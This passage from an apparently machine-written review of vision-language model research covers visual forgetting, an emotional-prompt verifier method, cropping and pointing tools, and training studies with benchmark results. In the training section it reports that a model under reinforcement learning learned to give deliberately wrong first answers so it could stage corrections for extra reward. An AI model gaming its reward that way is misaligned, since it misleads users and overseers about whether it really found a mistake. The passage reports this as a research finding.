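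They attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", in which the share of the model's attention that goes to the picture shrinks almost to nothing as the reasoning gets longer. Some shrinkage is unavoidable as more text competes with a fixed number of image tokens, and attention has proved a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Better evidence comes from their intervention, in which inserting the picture again at four points in the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" gave a smaller gain. The reinserted picture contained no new detail, so it must have helped the models use what they already had.

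*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an odder method, which involves telling the model that the user is upset. A second model, called the verifier, judges the first answer. If the verifier rejects it, the original model gets the question again with a message such as "I'm feeling really sad and disappointed right now." The verifier then chooses between the old and new answers.

The method's gains on perception tests were uneven. MMVP has 150 pairs of similar pictures, and a pair counts only if the model answers correctly for both. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a gain of 11 pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 41.3% to 45.3%, a gain of 6. MMVP's questions have two options, so guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, which is about what LLaVA-1.5 scored after the improvement. On BLINK, a broader test of perception, neither model gained as much as half a point.

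The sad message may not have caused the gains. In one of the researchers' examples, LLaVA-1.5 or a similar target model describes a white stripe on a car as blue, and the verifier rejects the answer because it correctly identifies the stripe as white. When the target model then answers "white", the verifier picks that answer. The final answer therefore depends on how accurately both models perceive the image, and a neutral request to try again might have produced the same second answer.

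Nguyen and colleagues did compare emotional messages with neutral ones, but on a safety benchmark. Harmful requests succeeded 71.6% of the time with no intervention, 69.1% with the verifier alone, 48.6% with a neutral request to review the answer and 31.2% with the emotional message. The emotional wording evidently made the model more cautious about harmful requests. But a model can refuse more requests without perceiving anything better, so this result doesn't show that emotional wording helps a model see a stripe.

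### Examining the picture again

Tools that crop or zoom in on an image can give a model evidence that it didn't have before. If a photograph is 3,000 pixels square and contains a cup 90 pixels wide, LLaVA-1.5 would shrink the photograph to 336 pixels and the cup to about 10, which is less than the width of one patch. If the software first crops the photograph to a region 600 pixels wide around the cup, the resized cup is about 50 pixels wide and spans between three and four patches.

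Marking each item, as Moondream-2B's counting mode does, helps a model keep count. If the marks are drawn on the picture, a user can spot an unmarked item, such as a leg, however confident the model sounds. Models can also write and run code, for example to count separate patches of one colour or measure a line in pixels. Code works better on plain shapes on a white page than on a photograph in which two white cups touch.

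BlindTest scores rose from 58% in 2024 to the roughly 90% that OpenAI reported for o3 and o4-mini. Tools don't explain all of that rise, because the newer models were also better in other ways. On VLMBias, tools added only about two points to o4-mini's accuracy. Even that comparison is imperfect, because o4-mini used tools in ChatGPT but answered without them through OpenAI's developer interface.

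o4-mini used its tools on fewer than a third of the questions, but the breakdown shows that low use was only part of the problem.

| Pictures | Questions on which o4-mini used tools | Correct when it used them |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 39.6% | 8.3% |
| Logos | 10.9% | 68.8% |
| Flags | 38.8% | 60.0% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Game boards | 26.8% | 53.3% |
| Optical illusions | 6.8% | 76.5% |
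| Patterned grids | 47.3% | 19.2% |

o4-mini used tools most often on the grids and the animals, where it still got most answers wrong, and seldom on the logos, where it did well with them, perhaps because it picked the easier ones.

On the animals, the percentages work out to six right answers out of 182, all of them with tools. Even with tools, o4-mini gave the usual number of legs 79% of the time. The models had done much better when the researchers cropped the images to the legs beforehand. One possible reason is that o4-mini saw the whole animal before it cropped anything, so its prior had already influenced its answer.

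Vo and colleagues attribute the low tool use to overconfidence. Without tools, o4-mini reported an average confidence of 85% but got about a fifth of the answers right. An overconfident model is less likely to check its answers, so it tends not to use tools on the confident errors that they could fix.

Two open models, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B, provide better evidence that marking items improves counting. Both can point to items without being told to, and the wording of the question changed how often they did. When asked questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?", they pointed 39% of the time and were right 29% of the time. When told to "Count the legs", they pointed 63% of the time and were right 45% of the time. The same change of wording raised accuracy by only about one percentage point for the five commercial models, which had no pointing mode, so the extra pointing probably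 caused most of Molmo's gain.

When they pointed, the two Molmo models answered 83% and 90% of the animal questions correctly. But pointing didn't help with every kind of picture. Both models still scored below 15% on the patterned grids, and Molmo-7B-D did worse on the chess pieces when it pointed, scoring 8% against 24% overall.

Among more recent models, the clearest comparison is for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored about 20 points higher on the BabyVision puzzles with a tool than without one. Many of these puzzles suit code, which can follow a tangled line pixel by pixel. A question about a five-legged dog is different because nothing in it suggests that the model should measure anything.

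Tools work best when the model never had the necessary information. Coding agents were almost always right about how long a job had taken when a tool gave them the elapsed time. A timer would also have fixed the error in Husk's exchange, provided the model started it. More frames can supply missing information about a video, but they help only up to a point. Even when Gemini 3.6 Flash received pictures of every bounce of a ball, it almost never counted ten or more bounces correctly.

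### What training changes

Ding and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-VL-8B to correct itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. Each attempt, or rollout, contained a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Too few attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right second one for the model to learn from them. The researchers therefore created more examples by pairing wrong first answers with right second answers from other attempts at the same question. Eight attempts yield 64 possible pairings of first and second answers, from which they chose a balanced set.

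When Ding and colleagues gave extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the model learned to give a wrong first answer so that it could correct it, even though its reasoning had been sound. They prevented this by training only the second answer at first. Because a model can learn to stage corrections, users can't take a visible correction as proof that it found a real mistake.

The new method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.2% to 71.7%. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 70.7% on the same data, so learning to self-correct added about one point and general practice at solving problems accounted for most of the rest of the gain, though the new method took about 28% less training time per step. Revision had a similarly small effect with Sherlock's training method. After training on 20,000 annotated examples, an 11-billion-parameter model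 averaged 64.1% on eight benchmarks with its first answers and 65.4% after revising them.

The model that Ding and colleagues trained also improved on text-only tests, including competition mathematics. This is good evidence of transfer, but it suggests that the model got better at reasoning in general, not necessarily at seeing. The seven benchmarks lean towards mathematics, charts and university-level problems. On HallusionBench, which includes some altered pictures, the model's score rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, but an ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 63.7%.

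Tian and colleagues trained perception more directly. They gave the model true and false statements about the picture at several points in its reasoning and rewarded it for telling them apart. The trained model scored 2 to 4 points higher on average than strong alternatives.

Another approach is to train models on far more examples of the judgments they get wrong. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues trained several open models on about eight million questions and answers, most of them about space. Existing collections had few questions about changes of viewpoint, so the researchers generated 4.5 million new examples, emphasizing questions of that kind.

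The trained models' best scores were 68.8% on VSI-Bench, 43.3% on MMSI-Bench and 85.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can build up a scene from a few views. In the same group's earlier comparison, the top scores were 57.9% on VSI-Bench and 41.8% on MMSI-Bench. People score 79.2% on VSI-Bench and about 97% on MMSI-Bench, so training closed about half of the gap between models and people on VSI-Bench but hardly any of it on MMSI-Bench.

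The results are best where the training most resembled the test. The training data included MindCube's practice questions, which don't overlap with the test questions. It also drew on ScanNet and ScanNet++, two of the collections of scanned rooms used to build VSI-Bench, though not necessarily the same rooms. By contrast, researchers wrote MMSI-Bench's questions by hand.

Cai and colleagues also report gains on some spatial tasks that seem unrelated to the training, and on robot manipulation without any further training. They report that the gains were levelling off as the data grew, and that having the model write out its spatial reasoning didn't reliably help.

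*Video-MME-Logical* (Kwan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses generated videos for 25 tasks, such as following a ball under shuffled cups, counting symbols as they appear and comparing the speeds of moving objects. Each task has easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder ones are longer or more complex. People scored 95.9% overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.6% and GPT-5.4 22.7%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on up to 500,000 easy examples with written reasoning. The table shows the model's overall accuracy and its results on two of the five task groups.

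| Training examples | Overall | Counting, easy | Counting, hard | Movement, easy | Movement, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 25,000 | 36.8% | 43.6% | 20.4% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| 125,000 | 36.9% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| 375,000 | 39.2% | 41.6% | 3.2% | 82.5% | 69.5% |
| 500,000 | 37.7% | 40.0% | 2.4% | 87.0% | 66.0% |
| People | 95.9% | 97.6% | 93.2% | 98.5% | 93.5% |

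The first 25,000 examples produced nearly all of the overall gain. After that, the model kept improving on movement, including in hard videos, which it hadn't trained on. But its score on hard counting questions fell from 20.4% to 3.2% at the training set size that gave the best overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, scored 30.8% on the same questions. Perhaps the trained model learned habits that work only on easy videos, such as giving small totals, but Kwan and colleagues don't test this.

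Kwan and colleagues left the vision encoder and the projection unchanged, so all of the improvement came from the language model. As with the coloured blocks in BedBench, the model had been receiving usable visual information but couldn't turn it into right answers. Training the encoder as well, or using a model larger than their eight-billion-parameter one, might help with the remaining errors. All of their videos are computer-generated, so the gains may not carry over to recordings of real events.

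All these training studies mainly report accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models became less confident about the questions they still get wrong. If Qwen3-VL-8B had stated 95% confidence in every answer before and after training on 375,000 videos, its expected calibration error would have fallen only from 0.83 to 0.56. Training aimed at stated confidence can reduce that error further, but it has mostly used mathematical diagrams and similar problems. A useful experiment would combine the two kinds of training and then compare the model's confidence on easy and hard counting. If it stated 90% for both, a user couldn't tell that its answers were right about 40% of the time on the easy videos and 3% on the hard ones.
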